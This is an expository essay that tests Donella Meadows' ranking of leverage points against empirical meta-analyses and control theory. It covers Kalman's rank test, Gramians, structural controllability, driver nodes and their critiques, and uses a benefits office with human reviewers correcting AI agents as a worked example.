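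The review is more informative about why researchers choose particular interventions. Engineering studies mostly dealt with parameters, while studies of local communities and politics concentrated on design and intent. Dorninger and colleagues want more research on the deeper levels, but they adopt Meadows' claim that those levels are more powerful without testing it. They also call research on parameters indispensable to policy and warn that changing values doesn't always improve outcomes.

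Household energy allows a more direct comparison, since researchers have tested both payments and information there. In *Behavioral, Information, and Monetary Interventions to Reduce Energy Consumption in Households*, Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues (2025) pooled 192 studies covering about 6.5 million households. The average intervention reduced energy use by roughly 4 to 6 per cent. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.13 after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Payments had the largest average effect, followed by some forms of motivation and information.

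Payments had no such lead when people were choosing appliances. *Meta-analysis on comparative impact of behavioral, information, and monetary interventions* (Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues, 2026) pooled 53 studies of whether people would buy efficient models. The table gives the results as Fisher's Z, a measure of association on which zero means no effect, and shows the places in Meadows' list where each intervention fits most naturally.

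| Intervention | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Place in Meadows' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 | Information flows (6) |
| Energy labels | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.12 | Information flows (6) |
| Rebates | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 | Parameters (12) or rules (5) |
| Subsidies | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.16 | Parameters (12) or rules (5) |

Loans had no detectable effect, though only three studies tested them. The differences between the four interventions in the table are too small to rank them. The effects may also be overestimated, because the interventions influenced what people said they would buy more than what people actually bought. Some households also used their efficient appliances more, which cancelled part of the saving.

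Whether these results support Meadows' ranking depends on whether payments count as parameters or rules. She lists subsidies as parameters, which she ranks below information, and incentives as rules, which she ranks above it. Payments had a larger effect on energy use than information did, which contradicts her ranking if payments are parameters and supports it if they are rules.

Changing equipment can also work well. *Residential energy efficiency interventions* reports that giving households efficient light bulbs, or selling them cheaply, cut electricity use by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. That is larger than the average in the 2025 review of payments and information, even though replacing bulbs would count as a low-ranked physical change. But the estimate rests on two studies, in Ethiopia and Kyrgyzstan, and the effect in Kyrgyzstan was about a third of that in Ethiopia.

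None of these comparisons holds effort constant. A large rebate might outperform a label because someone spent more money on it, whereas Meadows uses "leverage" to mean a large effect from a small change. The trials also didn't test changes to goals or paradigms, about which she makes her strongest claims. She might object that using a few per cent less electricity doesn't change a system's pattern of behaviour, but that objection would also rule out her own meter story, which measures only how much electricity people used.

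### What would count against the ranking?

No result can count against Meadows' ranking if analysts classify an intervention after seeing its result. Suppose a city doubles its tax on water, and consumption levels off after growing for decades. This appears to contradict the ranking, which puts taxes last. But Meadows makes an exception for parameters that set off something higher on the list, so a defender can say that the tax strengthened a balancing loop between scarcity and use, and credit the loop. If the tax had failed, the same defender could have called it a mere parameter.

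The top of the ranking is similarly hard to disprove. If a campaign to change a paradigm achieves nothing, a defender can say that the paradigm never really changed, or, if the campaign makes matters worse, that people pushed in the wrong direction. It can also be unclear where an intervention belongs on the list. The Toxic Release Inventory could count as a change to information flows or to rules, since it supplied information through a legal rule.

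In a fair test, analysts who didn't know the results would first assign each intervention to one leverage point, and someone else would estimate its cost. Only then would anyone compare the effects. The ranking would be wrong if changes to parameters regularly did as much as changes to rules or goals at the same cost, and too vague to test if the analysts couldn't agree on where interventions belonged. Dorninger and colleagues tried out their coding scheme on 12 papers and cross-checked one another's decisions, so part of this test is practical. But they let one intervention count at several levels, and a test of the ranking would have to assign each intervention to only one.

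*Transforming Systems with Leverage Points*, by the training organisation Systems Thinking Alliance, lists the lack of empirical testing and of tools for evaluating a leverage point among the criticisms of Meadows' framework. It suggests simulations and pilot programmes, which could show whether a particular intervention works. But supporting a general ranking would require many such results, with each intervention classified by leverage point before it was tested.

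Defenders of the list usually say that Meadows offered it as an invitation to think more broadly about changing systems, not as a law. On this view it works like a checklist, which can be useful without being true or false. *A Tale of Two Conceptual Tools*, by Laven, Mazé and Wallace, uses the twelve items this way, to sort the actions in an Australian water company's plan for reusing more of its resources and look for gaps. Laven had led the plan's development and did most of the analysis afterwards, so the exercise shows that the list can organise a review, but not that it would have led the company to a better plan.

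This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the ranking. A checklist doesn't need an order, so anyone who defends the list as a checklist can't also argue that a new goal will do more than a new tax because goals rank higher. Researchers could test whether the list is useful as a checklist by giving two groups of planners the same simulated city, showing Meadows' list to only one group, and comparing how well the cities did.

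### Jenal's case against leverage points

Jenal respects Meadows' work and thinks her essay helps people understand systems, but he would not call her twelve ideas leverage points. When someone pushes one end of a lever, the other end moves predictably. Jenal thinks the word encourages people to look for places where they can force a system towards their own goals.

Jenal's deeper objection comes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who argued that a person pursuing a purpose notices only part of a circular process. They see that an action leads to a result they want, but miss how the result acts back on its causes. Jenal gives the example of a development agency working in an African country that hired a university to draw detailed diagrams of feedback loops. The researchers picked out the most influential variables. To turn these into projects, they cut out parts of the diagrams and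 redrew them as straight chains of cause and effect, which Jenal thinks defeated the purpose of drawing the loops.

The same thing could easily happen in the benefits office. A plan might say that more audits will catch more errors and so reduce wrongful refusals. But if experienced caseworkers carry out the audits, they will have less time for appeals, and people who were wrongly refused will wait longer for a correction. The plan's single chain of cause and effect leaves out this delay.

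Laven and colleagues report a related objection from Chan and colleagues (2020), that the framework is poorly suited to social systems because the people in them have competing purposes that change over time. Caseworkers, claimants and ministers, for example, may each try to defeat an intervention.

The best reply to Jenal is that system dynamics exists largely to correct the mistake he describes. In *Urban Dynamics*, Forrester objected to the straight causal chain from more housing to fewer people without homes because it ignores who moves in and where employers can build. Even if his conclusion is doubtful, he was restoring the feedback loops that the chain left out. The development agency could have done the same by testing its projects in the full diagram before starting them, then monitoring the variables it had cut out while the projects were under way.

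People responsible for an institution also have to act somewhere, because a minister who declines to choose a leverage point leaves the existing rules in force, and those rules affect claimants too. Jenal approvingly quotes Meadows' conclusion that power has less to do with pushing leverage points than with "strategically, profoundly, madly letting go". That may be good advice for someone who trusts a diagram too much, but it doesn't help the minister decide whether to change the audits or the appeals procedure.

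## What does the rank test for controllability prove?

A minister with a linear model of the benefits office could use Kalman's rank test to determine whether the available inputs can take the office to any state in that model. The result is exact and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about which interventions are powerful. But passing the test shows only that a suitable sequence of inputs exists, however large or strange those inputs may be.

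### Why powers of a matrix appear

The single tub needed one equation. For a system with $N$ stocks, engineers collect all the equations into one:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bu$$

Here $x$ is the list of stocks and $u$ the list of inputs. $A$ is a matrix, a square table of numbers in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the effect of stock $j$ on the rate of change of stock $i$. $B$ records how strongly each input acts on each stock directly. The system is controllable exactly when

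$$\text{rank}\,[B,\ AB,\ A^2B,\ \dots,\ A^{N-1}B] = N$$

The rank is the number of independent directions among the columns. If it equals $N$, the inputs can move the state in every direction.

Powers of $A$ appear because an input spreads through the system link by link. It first changes the stocks it acts on directly, in the directions given by $B$. Those stocks change the ones they act on, which adds $AB$, and these change others, which adds $A^2B$. Liu and Barabási (2015) derive the condition in *Control Principles of Complex Networks* by expanding the solution of the equation as a series. Every state the inputs can reach from zero is a weighted sum of the columns of these matrices. The list stops at $A^{N-1}B$ because $A^N$ is a weighted sum of the lower powers, so $A^NB$ adds no new direction.

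In the example of two tubs on one pipe, the pipe splits the water equally, so $B = (0.5, 0.5)$. If both drains remove a tenth of the contents per minute, $AB = (-0.05, -0.05)$, which lies along the same line as $B$, so the rank is 1 and the system fails the test. If the right-hand drain removes a fifth instead, $AB = (-0.05, -0.1)$ and the rank is 2. The person can now make the tubs' contents differ by adding water and waiting while the right one drains faster.

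### A weak link still passes

Suppose ministers can hire extra human reviewers to correct the AI agents' decisions, and the agents become more accurate as they learn from the corrections. Let $u$ be the rate of hiring, $x_1$ the number of extra reviewers and $x_2$ the gain in accuracy, each measured from its usual level. Both fade over time, as reviewers leave and new kinds of claim arrive:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + u, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = e\,x_1 - x_2$$

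The number $e$ is the strength of the link from corrections to accuracy. In this model $B = (1, 0)$ and $AB = (-1, e)$, and the matrix with these two columns has determinant $e$. The columns are independent unless the determinant is zero, so the office passes the test for every non-zero $e$, even one as small as 0.000001.

The rank test does not measure how much effort control takes. Engineers usually measure that effort as the integral of the squared input. Suppose the minister wants to raise $x_2$ by one unit and have $x_1$ back at its usual level at the end. With no deadline, the least possible effort is $8/e^2$, which is 8 when $e = 1$ and 80,000 when $e = 0.01$. The input reaches $x_2$ only through the link, so a link 100 times weaker requires inputs 100 times larger, and squaring them makes the effort 10,000 times larger.

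The squaring is a convention. Liu and Barabási note that a rocket's fuel use grows in proportion to its thrust, while the energy lost in some circuits grows with the square of the voltage. If the cost of hiring is proportional to the number of people hired, the weak link makes the change 100 times as expensive, which could still be far more than a ministry can pay. The number of extra reviewers would also have to pass 100 units along the way, because $x_2$ cannot rise to one unit while $e\,x_1$ is below one. The ministry might run out of qualified applicants long before then, but the rank test does not limit the size of the inputs or the values the other stocks take along the way.

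### Measuring the effort with the Gramian

Engineers calculate the least effort from a matrix called the controllability Gramian:

$$W(T) = \int_0^T \exp(At)\,BB^{\mathsf T}\exp(A^{\mathsf T}t)\,dt$$

The term $\exp(At)B$ describes the effect that remains from a brief push after time $t$, once it has spread through the links and partly faded. The Gramian $W(T)$ adds up these effects over the available time $T$. Moving the system from zero to a target state $v$ by time $T$ takes an input energy of at least $v^{\mathsf T}W(T)^{-1}v$. The inverse exists exactly when the system passes the rank test, so the Gramian shows whether the system is controllable and also gives the minimum energy needed to reach each state.

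For the reviewers and the agents, with no deadline,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & e/4 \\ e/4 & e^2/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-right entry of the inverse is $8/e^2$, the figure given above. A deadline raises the least effort, to about $34/e^2$ if the minister wants the change within one unit of time.

The Gramian also determines the shape of the ellipse, centered on the starting point, that contains every state one unit of effort can reach. With $e = 1$, the ellipse extends about 0.8 units in its longest direction and 0.3 in its shortest. With $e = 0.01$, those distances are 0.7 and 0.0035. The second ellipse is almost a line, but the system would fail the rank test only if the ellipse collapsed completely.

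Liu and Barabási report that when someone steers a network through a single node, the effort needed in the most difficult direction grows exponentially with the number of nodes in the network. If they steer through several nodes, the exponent is roughly the total number of nodes divided by the number they steer. Doubling the number of steered nodes therefore halves the exponent, which can greatly reduce the effort. So someone with limited resources should usually steer more than the minimum number of nodes needed to control the network.

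Weak links also make the rank test unreliable on a computer. Suppose 20 stocks form a chain, each acting on the next with strength 0.1, with one input at the start. The chain passes the test in exact arithmetic, but the last stock's only nonzero entry in the matrix is $0.1^{19}$. Software that works to about 16 digits will normally treat this as zero and report that the chain is uncontrollable. That answer is mathematically wrong but may be more useful, since steering the last stock would require an impractically large input.

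The Gramian can also help people choose where to act. One common measure is the logarithm of its determinant, which grows with the volume of states that a given effort can reach. Liu and Barabási report that an extra input adds less to this measure than it would add to a smaller set of inputs. People can therefore choose inputs one at a time, always taking the one that raises the measure most, and be sure the result is not too far from the best. Engineers have used this property to place controls in a model of the European power grid.

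### Reaching a state without being able to stay there

Controllability guarantees that the system can reach the chosen state, but the system may leave it at once. In the example, the minister can raise accuracy by one unit and end with no extra reviewers. Without extra corrections, the gain then fades to about 37 per cent of its original size after one unit of time. To keep the whole gain, the ministry would have to maintain $1/e$ units of extra reviewers permanently, which is 100 units when $e = 0.01$.

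To hold several quantities at freely chosen levels, a controller needs at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011, *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*). A single input might be enough to make a system of 100 stocks controllable, but it could hold only one of them at a chosen level. A minister who wants to keep both the backlog and the rate of wrongful refusals at chosen levels therefore needs at least two independent inputs, even if the office passes the rank test with one.

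### When nobody knows the strengths of the links

The rank test requires every number in $A$ and $B$, which people who study social systems rarely have. They may know that corrections affect the agents' accuracy without knowing how much. In 1974 the control theorist C.-T. Lin showed how to judge controllability from a map of the links alone. Lin treated each missing link as a fixed zero and each existing link as a number that could take any value independently of the others. A system is structurally controllable if some choice of these numbers passes Kalman's rank test. If one choice passes, almost all do, and any choice that fails can be made to pass by changing the numbers slightly.

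Lin proved that a network with given inputs can fail to be structurally controllable in only two ways. One is that some node has no chain of links leading to it from any input, so the controller cannot affect it. The other is a dilation, a group of nodes that receives links from fewer nodes and inputs, combined, than it has members. For example, a dilation occurs when a manager can influence two subordinates only through a single shared instruction. The manager can affect both subordinates but cannot control them independently.

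Structural controllability can be tested without the missing numbers, but the test therefore ignores the ones that determine the effort. The office with $e = 0.01$ and the office with $e = 1$ have the same map, so both pass. The test also assumes that strengths are independent, which may not hold. Lin's method treats the identical drains on the two tubs as a rare coincidence, but manufacturers make identical drains on purpose, and an agency that installs copies of one AI system in every office does something similar.

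### Counting driver nodes

Lin's theorem applies to a given set of inputs. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, used it to find the smallest number of inputs that would make a whole network controllable. Trying every possible set of nodes would take $2^N - 1$ tests, which is too many to run even for a network of 100 nodes.

They replaced this search with a standard problem called maximum matching. A matching is a set of links in which no two links start at the same node and no two end at the same node. A maximum matching contains as many links as possible. Each node at the end of a chosen link can receive its signal through the network, and each of the others needs its own input. These others are the driver nodes. If $|M^*|$ is the number of links in a maximum matching, the smallest number of driver nodes is

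$$N_D = \max(N - |M^*|,\ 1)$$

For example, suppose a ministry directs a northern and a southern office, and each of these directs one local branch. A matching can use only one of the ministry's two links, say the one to the north, plus the link from each regional office to its branch. Of the five nodes, only the ministry and the southern office then have no matched link pointing to them, so these two are the driver nodes. Choosing the ministry's other link would have made the northern office the second driver instead. Large networks can have an enormous number of driver sets of the same minimum size.

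A related measure, control centrality, is the number of independent directions in which one node could steer the network by itself. It equals the rank of Kalman's matrix when the only input goes to that node, for almost any choice of link strengths. In this small network the ministry scores three out of five, a regional office two and a branch one. In *Controlling complex policy problems*, Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017) used both measures to look for leverage points in Forrester's world model, and found that 53 per cent of the variables were driver nodes. Like structural controllability, control centrality does not reflect how strong the links are, so the stock $x_1$ in the earlier example scores two out of two however weak its link to $x_2$ is.

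Liu and colleagues applied the matching method to 37 real networks. The table gives a selection.

| Network | Nodes | Share that must be driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger of two maps) | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli* (larger of two maps) | 1,550 | 89.1% |
| Ownership among US corporations | 7,253 | 82.0% |
| Web pages at nd.edu | 325,729 | 67.7% |
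| Little Rock food web | 183 | 54.1% |
| Email contacts | 3,188 | 42.6% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 16.5% |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 13.4% |
| Users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
| People in a consulting firm | 46 | 4.3% |
| People in a manufacturing firm | 77 | 1.3% |

The researchers had expected gene networks to be easy to control and social networks to be hard, but they found the opposite. The number of links per node explains much of the difference. The manufacturing firm has about 29 links per person, so a matching can reach almost everyone, while the larger yeast map has about three links per gene. How unevenly the links are spread across nodes also matters. A hub with hundreds of outgoing links can use only one of them in a matching, so many of its neighbours need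 their own inputs. Driver nodes therefore tend to be poorly connected, not hubs.

To check this explanation, Liu and colleagues rewired the networks at random. In the yeast gene network, the share of driver nodes stayed at 96.5 per cent when they kept each gene's number of incoming and outgoing links, but fell to 8.3 per cent when they rewired the links freely. The pattern is strong but has exceptions, such as the Little Rock food web, where the share fell from 54 to 20 per cent even though each species kept its number of links.

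The figure for the manufacturing firm means that one person is enough to control the other 76 if people respond linearly and the controller has unlimited inputs. The effort of steering through a single node can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the figure does not show that a firm's owners could run it by instructing one well-chosen employee.

### Five genes or 80 per cent of them?

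Biologists objected almost immediately to the finding that full control of a gene network takes about 80 per cent of its nodes. Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, pointed out that experimenters had already turned one type of mammalian cell into another by activating five or fewer genes out of about 30,000, which is hard to reconcile with the 80 per cent figure.

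Liu, Slotine and Barabási replied that the experiments had achieved something easier than full control. A cell type is a stable state that a cell tends to settle into, and moving a cell between a few such states doesn't require the ability to set every gene to an arbitrary level. In their example, one hub acts on many other genes. Controlling the differences between those genes takes almost as many inputs as there are genes, but one input at the hub is enough if the differences don't matter.

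This reply is convincing, and it applies to social systems too. Ministers want to move the office from a bad pattern of behaviour to a better one, without needing to bring every claimant's file to an arbitrary state. A count of the inputs needed for full control may therefore greatly exaggerate how hard their task is.

The rest of the reply weakens the 80 per cent figure. The three researchers said that maps of gene regulation were very incomplete, and estimated that the share would drop to about 11 per cent if better maps revealed ten times as many links. The figure therefore reflects the maps available in 2011 at least as much as the cells themselves. Maps of who influences whom in a government office are likely to be incomplete too.

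The result also depends on what the nodes and links represent. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) puts the changing quantities on the links instead of the nodes, which might suit a network where people pass different messages to different contacts. In this model, gene networks are particularly easy to control.

### The dispute over self-links

Cowan and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection. In most of the networks that Liu, Slotine and Barabási studied, the data contained no links from a node to itself. In a linear model, a quantity without such a link stays constant unless something else changes it. But proteins break down, animals die and a neuron's activity returns to its resting level. A model should represent each of these processes as a self-link, because the rate of change depends on the quantity's current level.

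One input is enough to control any network in which every node has a self-link of its own strength. If the links between nodes are removed, each node decays at a different rate, and one input connects to all of them, the network passes Kalman's test for the same reason as the pair of tubs with different drains. Since one choice of strengths passes, Lin's theorem implies that almost every choice does, including those with links between nodes. With these self-links, the yeast network would need one independent input instead of more than 4,000.

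Cowan and his colleagues called the conclusion that one input could control a cell or an ecosystem "neither reasonable nor practical." They therefore questioned whether structural controllability was the right tool for real networks.

Liu and Barabási accepted the mathematics, which also follows from their own matching theorem, but disputed the assumption that self-links have independent strengths. If all the self-links are equally strong, the number of driver nodes is the same as with no self-links. If some nodes have self-links of one shared strength and the rest have none, the number is lowest when half the nodes have them. The number of inputs needed can therefore range from one to thousands, depending on what the modeller assumes about rates of decay.

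A system can pass the rank test and still take a great deal of effort to steer. Suppose one tub's drain removes 10 per cent of its water per minute and the other's removes 20 per cent. Raising one tub a litre above its usual level while lowering the other by a litre takes an effort of about 41, with no deadline. If the second drain removes 10.1 per cent instead, the same change takes about 130,000. The tubs pass the rank test in both cases, and fail it only when the drains are exactly equal. Cowan and colleagues therefore recommend asking whether a system is "almost uncontrollable", which can be determined from the Gramian. That question is more useful to anyone with limited resources, but answering it requires the link strengths that structural controllability was designed to do without.

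### Leaving the straight line

All these results concern linear models, and Forrester insisted that social systems are nonlinear. Engineers often deal with this by linearising, which means replacing a curved relationship with its tangent at one point. If the linearised model passes the rank test at an equilibrium, where the system would stay if left alone, the real system is controllable in some neighbourhood of that equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't give its size. Weak links make this a serious limitation because they require large inputs, which take the system away from the point where the linear model is accurate.

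A nonlinear system can fail the linearised test and still be controllable. Liu and Barabási give the example of a parked car with its wheels straight. In the linearised model, the driver can move the car forwards and backwards and turn its front wheels, but cannot shift it sideways or change its heading. Drivers do both when they park in a tight space, by steering as they move back and forth. No test as general as Kalman's exists for nonlinear systems, and researchers mostly look for weaker properties that are easier to check.

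Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, tested structural predictions on Boolean networks, in which every variable is either on or off and changes according to a logical rule. Their simplest network had three variables. The first affected the other two, and the second also affected the third. The structural method predicts that controlling the first variable is enough to control the whole network. Gates and Rocha checked all 64 possible sets of rules for this network and found that the prediction was right for only 8.

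That count makes the prediction look a little worse than it is, because 36 of the 64 sets contain a variable that is unaffected by its inputs. But the prediction was right for only 4 of the 20 sets in which every link had a real effect. For a loop of three variables that also act on themselves, the prediction was again that one variable would be enough, and this was wrong in 77 per cent of 4,096 cases.

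In models of living cells, the structural method both overestimated and underestimated how many variables must be controlled. For a model of how fruit fly embryos form segments, it gave four as the number of variables to control. Three were enough to move the model between all its stable patterns, but none of the recommended sets of four came close to full control, and the best could reach only about 7 per cent of the possible configurations on average. For the yeast cell cycle, the method identified cell size as sufficient by itself. Controlling it gave access to about 19 per cent of the stable patterns on average, and moving freely between all of them took four variables.

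The method's failure with on-off switches was arguably predictable, since switches are about as far from linear equations as a model can be, and Lin made no claim about them. But the failure still matters to someone applying the method to a benefits office, where many rules are also switches, such as an income limit above which a claimant receives nothing.

Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, compared the importance of individual nodes. They simulated ecosystems of plants and pollinators, based on maps of real ones, starting each simulation from a collapsed state. They held one pollinator species at a fixed abundance and gradually increased how much plants and pollinators benefited each other, until the other species recovered. A species counted as important if fixing its abundance let the others recover at a lower level of mutual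 benefit. They then counted how often each species appeared in 1,000 randomly chosen minimum driver sets.

Nodes high in one ranking tended to be low in the other. Well-connected species did most to rescue the ecosystem, but poorly connected ones were more likely to be driver nodes. Only one of 43 ecosystems showed a strong positive correlation between the rankings, and it had just six pollinator species. In part of a yeast gene network, several genes could not restore the network, yet they appeared in more than 80 per cent of the minimum driver sets.

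This comparison involves two different tasks, since rescuing a collapsed ecosystem means reaching one healthy state, while full control means being able to reach every state. A node often becomes a driver because no other node can steer it independently, which has little to do with its influence on the rest. A rare flower visited by one kind of bee might need its own input for that reason. The result is therefore strong evidence against treating driver nodes as leverage points, though it doesn't refute the matching theorem. Some of the driver genes produced no recovery however hard the simulation pushed them.

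### Control in the wrong direction

Kalman's test doesn't distinguish good states from bad ones. If the benefits office is controllable through ministers' inputs, ministers could use those inputs to raise wrongful refusals as well as reduce them, and so could anyone else who took control of the inputs. Passing the test therefore doesn't prevent ministers from pushing the wrong way, the mistake that worried Forrester. They still need a goal and a model good enough to show which inputs lead towards it.

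Full controllability may even be a bad sign in a model of a social system. Li (2020), in *Structural Control Analysis of System Dynamics Models*, argues that engineers want to be able to steer every part of a machine, but a realistic social model should allow only a limited set of histories. If a modeller can drive every variable to any value, the model can reproduce events that could never happen, so it explains very little. A model in which ministers could clear the whole backlog without staff or agents might pass the rank test easily, but only because the modeller had left out the link between decisions and the people or software that make them.

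## Can Meadows' items be expressed in control theory?

Eleven of Meadows' twelve items have at least a rough counterpart in control theory. To find them, Kalman's equation needs two companions, one for what people measure and one for how they respond:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx, \qquad u = K(r - y)$$

The matrix $C$ records which stocks someone measures, $r$ is the level they want those measurements to have, and $K$ is how strongly they respond to each gap. For the person filling the bathtub, $r$ was 100 litres and $K$ was a quarter.

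| Meadows' item | Closest formal object | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| 12. Parameters | Values of the entries in $A$ | A number that someone keeps adjusting is an input |
| 11. Buffers | Time constants (a stock divided by its outflow) | The cost of a bigger buffer |
| 10. Physical structure | Which entries of $A$ are not zero | The time and money that rebuilding takes |
| 9. Delays | Added states | A delay of fixed length needs infinitely many |
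| 8. Balancing loops | Gain of negative feedback | Few problems if responses are roughly linear |
| 7. Reinforcing loops | Gain of positive feedback | Limits to growth, which are nonlinear |
| 6. Information flows | What $C$ measures, and who receives each measurement | Whether people notice or believe it |
| 5. Rules | Limits on the inputs | Incentives, which change how people respond |
| 4. Self-organisation | Changes in $A$ and in the number of states | Structures that nobody listed in advance |
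| 3. Goals | The reference value $r$, or a cost function | Goals that the people inside don't recognise |
| 2. Paradigms | The choice of variables and of the model's boundary | Beliefs of the people inside the system |
| 1. Transcending paradigms | None | |

The matrix $A$ can represent much of the lower half of Meadows' list. A tax rate is the value of an entry, and a road network determines which entries are zero. A loop's gain is the product of the entries along it, so the loop is reinforcing if the product is positive and balancing if it is negative. Changing a loop's gain therefore requires changing an entry, so control theory gives no general reason to rank loops above parameters.

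Buffers translate well into control theory. When inflow rises and falls over a year, a reservoir that holds one month's flow passes about 89 per cent of the swing to the river below. One that holds twelve months' flow passes only 16 per cent, but takes twelve times as long to respond to a deliberate change.

The order of the upper half of Meadows' list has some formal basis. A modeller has to choose the variables before writing down $A$, and needs a goal before choosing $K$. This fits the principle that each higher item can reshape the ones below it. But the order only reflects what has to be defined first, and doesn't show that a new goal will improve the benefits office more than a faster report on the backlog.

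### Parameters and inputs

A tax rate and an inventory target are both numbers that someone sets. Li proposes a test that separates parameters from inputs. Take a number $z$, find how much it affects each stock's rate of change, and check whether that effect depends on the level of any stock:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \dot{x}_i}{\partial z\,\partial x_j}$$

Here $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate of change of stock $i$. $z$ is an input if the expression is zero for every pair of stocks, and a parameter otherwise.

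Suppose managers adjust their inventory $x$ towards a desired level $x^*$ over an adjustment time $T$, so that $dx/dt = (x^* - x)/T$. Raising $x^*$ by one unit adds $1/T$ to the rate of change, whatever the current inventory, so the desired level is an input. The effect of changing $T$ depends on the gap between $x^*$ and $x$, so the adjustment time is a parameter.

Li's version of the test sums the expression over all pairs of stocks, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose a fraction $z$ of waiting claims moves to the review stage each week. The flow removes $zx_1$ from the first stock and adds it to the second, so the two terms are $-1$ and $+1$, which sum to zero. Li's test would therefore classify $z$ as an input, although it is an entry in $A$. Flows from one stock to another are very common in system dynamics, so modellers should check each term separately.

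Li also claims that changing a parameter leaves the resting levels of the stocks unchanged. This is true of the inventory equation, which rests at $x^*$ for any $T$. It is false for a stock that simply drains:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u - \frac{x}{T}$$

This stock settles at $uT$. If 1,000 claims arrive each week and the average claim waits six weeks, the backlog settles at 6,000. If the average wait falls to three weeks, the backlog settles at 3,000. $T$ is a parameter by Li's own test, yet halving it halves the resting level. Even an adjustment time can change the resting level. If the inventory also loses $c$ units a week that the managers don't allow for, it settles at $x^* - cT$, so slower correction leaves a larger permanent shortfall.

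Li's claim would have been a theorem supporting Meadows' low opinion of parameters, but it is false. A weaker claim is true and closer to what she wrote. In each of these equations, changing $T$ alters the speed of adjustment and sometimes the final level, but not the pattern over time, because the stock still approaches that level smoothly.

A parameter can also become an input when an engineer linearises the model. Let $q = 1/T$ be the fraction of the backlog that the office decides each week, and suppose the office is at rest with a backlog of $x_0$ and a fraction of $q_0$. If managers change the fraction by a small amount $\rho$, the deviation $\xi$ of the backlog from $x_0$ follows

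$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = -q_0\,\xi - x_0\,\rho - \rho\,\xi$$

The last term is the product of two small quantities, so the engineer drops it. The remaining terms have the form of Kalman's equation, with $\rho$ as the input and $-x_0$ as its entry in $B$. The input has a larger effect when the backlog is larger. Raising the share of claims decided each week by one percentage point removes about 60 extra claims in the first week from a backlog of 6,000, but only 6 from a backlog of 600.

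Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, uses the severity of public restrictions as the input to a linearised version of the standard epidemic model. Restrictions change the infection rate, a parameter that multiplies the number of infectious people, so their effect is proportional to the number of people infectious at the time. The same tightening therefore prevents ten times as many infections when ten times as many people are infectious.

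Whether a tax rate belongs in $A$ or in $u$ depends on how a government uses it. The rate is part of $A$ if parliament sets it once and leaves it alone, and an input if the treasury keeps adjusting it. If the treasury adjusts it in response to the economy, the rate is also part of a balancing loop. Parameters such as tax rates are at the bottom of Meadows' list, but they can be the main thing a control engineer works with.

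### Reading a stock-and-flow diagram as a network

Li points out that arrows mean different things in system dynamics diagrams and in the control networks where researchers count driver nodes, though the two can look exactly alike. In a control network, an arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$ means that $x_1$ affects the rate of change of $x_2$. In a system dynamics diagram, many arrows lead to auxiliary variables, which the model recalculates at every moment from other variables. If $x_2$ is an auxiliary variable, the arrow means that $x_1$ directly determines its value.

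Whether a variable is a stock or an auxiliary variable can change the result of a controllability test. For example, a model might calculate both claims per caseworker and expected waiting time from the backlog, as auxiliary variables. The two would then always move together, so nobody could set them independently. In Li's example, a triangle of three variables is controllable if they are stocks but needs another input if they are auxiliary variables.

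Every delay contains a hidden stock, as the bathtub's slow gauge did, and overlooking it also causes errors. Li shows a small diagram that passes the structural test only if the modeller leaves out the stock inside a delay.

Models of firms and cities also contain many functions that cap a quantity or stop it from falling below zero. Li calls a variable "spanning" if inputs can take it through its whole range, which such limits often prevent. A standard inventory model has two inputs, the desired inventory and the desired quantity of goods on order, and two limits that stop the firm from ordering a negative quantity. Without the limits, either input could control both stocks. If the firm could cancel orders it had already placed, one limit would disappear, and the desired quantity on order would have full control, while the desired inventory would still have only partial control. In this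 model, a rule about cancelling orders therefore determines which of two goals is the more powerful input.

Li welcomes such limits, arguing that a credible social model should not be fully controllable. But a model can fail the rank test for reasons unrelated to realism, as the two identical tubs do. Li's advice is also inconsistent. Li defends the habit of making each stock's outflow shrink as the stock empties, partly because this makes the model more controllable. A better reason, which Li also gives, is that it helps keep stocks from becoming negative.

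### Feedback that leaves the rank unchanged

Suppose ministers follow a rule for their inputs but can still depart from it. Write $u = v - Kx$, where $-Kx$ is the rule and $v$ is whatever they add to it. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (A - BK)x + Bv$$

The rule has changed the matrix and therefore how the office behaves, but $A - BK$ always gives the same result in the rank test as $A$. The second block of columns in the test was $AB$ and is now $AB - B(KB)$. Every column of $B(KB)$ is a combination of the columns of $B$, which are already in the list, so subtracting them doesn't change the rank. The same argument works for the later blocks. In practice, ministers who dislike the rule can cancel it by including $+Kx$ in $v$.

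The earlier example of reviewers and AI agents shows how much this leaves out. If $e = 1$ and the ministry cuts its hiring of reviewers by $k$ for each unit of accuracy the agents gain, the office's growth or decay rates $s$ satisfy $(s+1)^2 + k = 0$.

With $k = 0$, a disturbance fades. With $k = 9$, the number of reviewers and the agents' accuracy oscillate about every 2.1 time units, and each swing is about 88 per cent smaller than the last. With $k = -4$, the ministry hires more reviewers as accuracy improves, and any disturbance eventually grows by a factor of about 2.7 per time unit. In Meadows' terms, the second case adds a strong balancing loop and the third adds a reinforcing one. She would expect the three offices to have very different futures, but the determinant in the rank test is 1 in all three cases.

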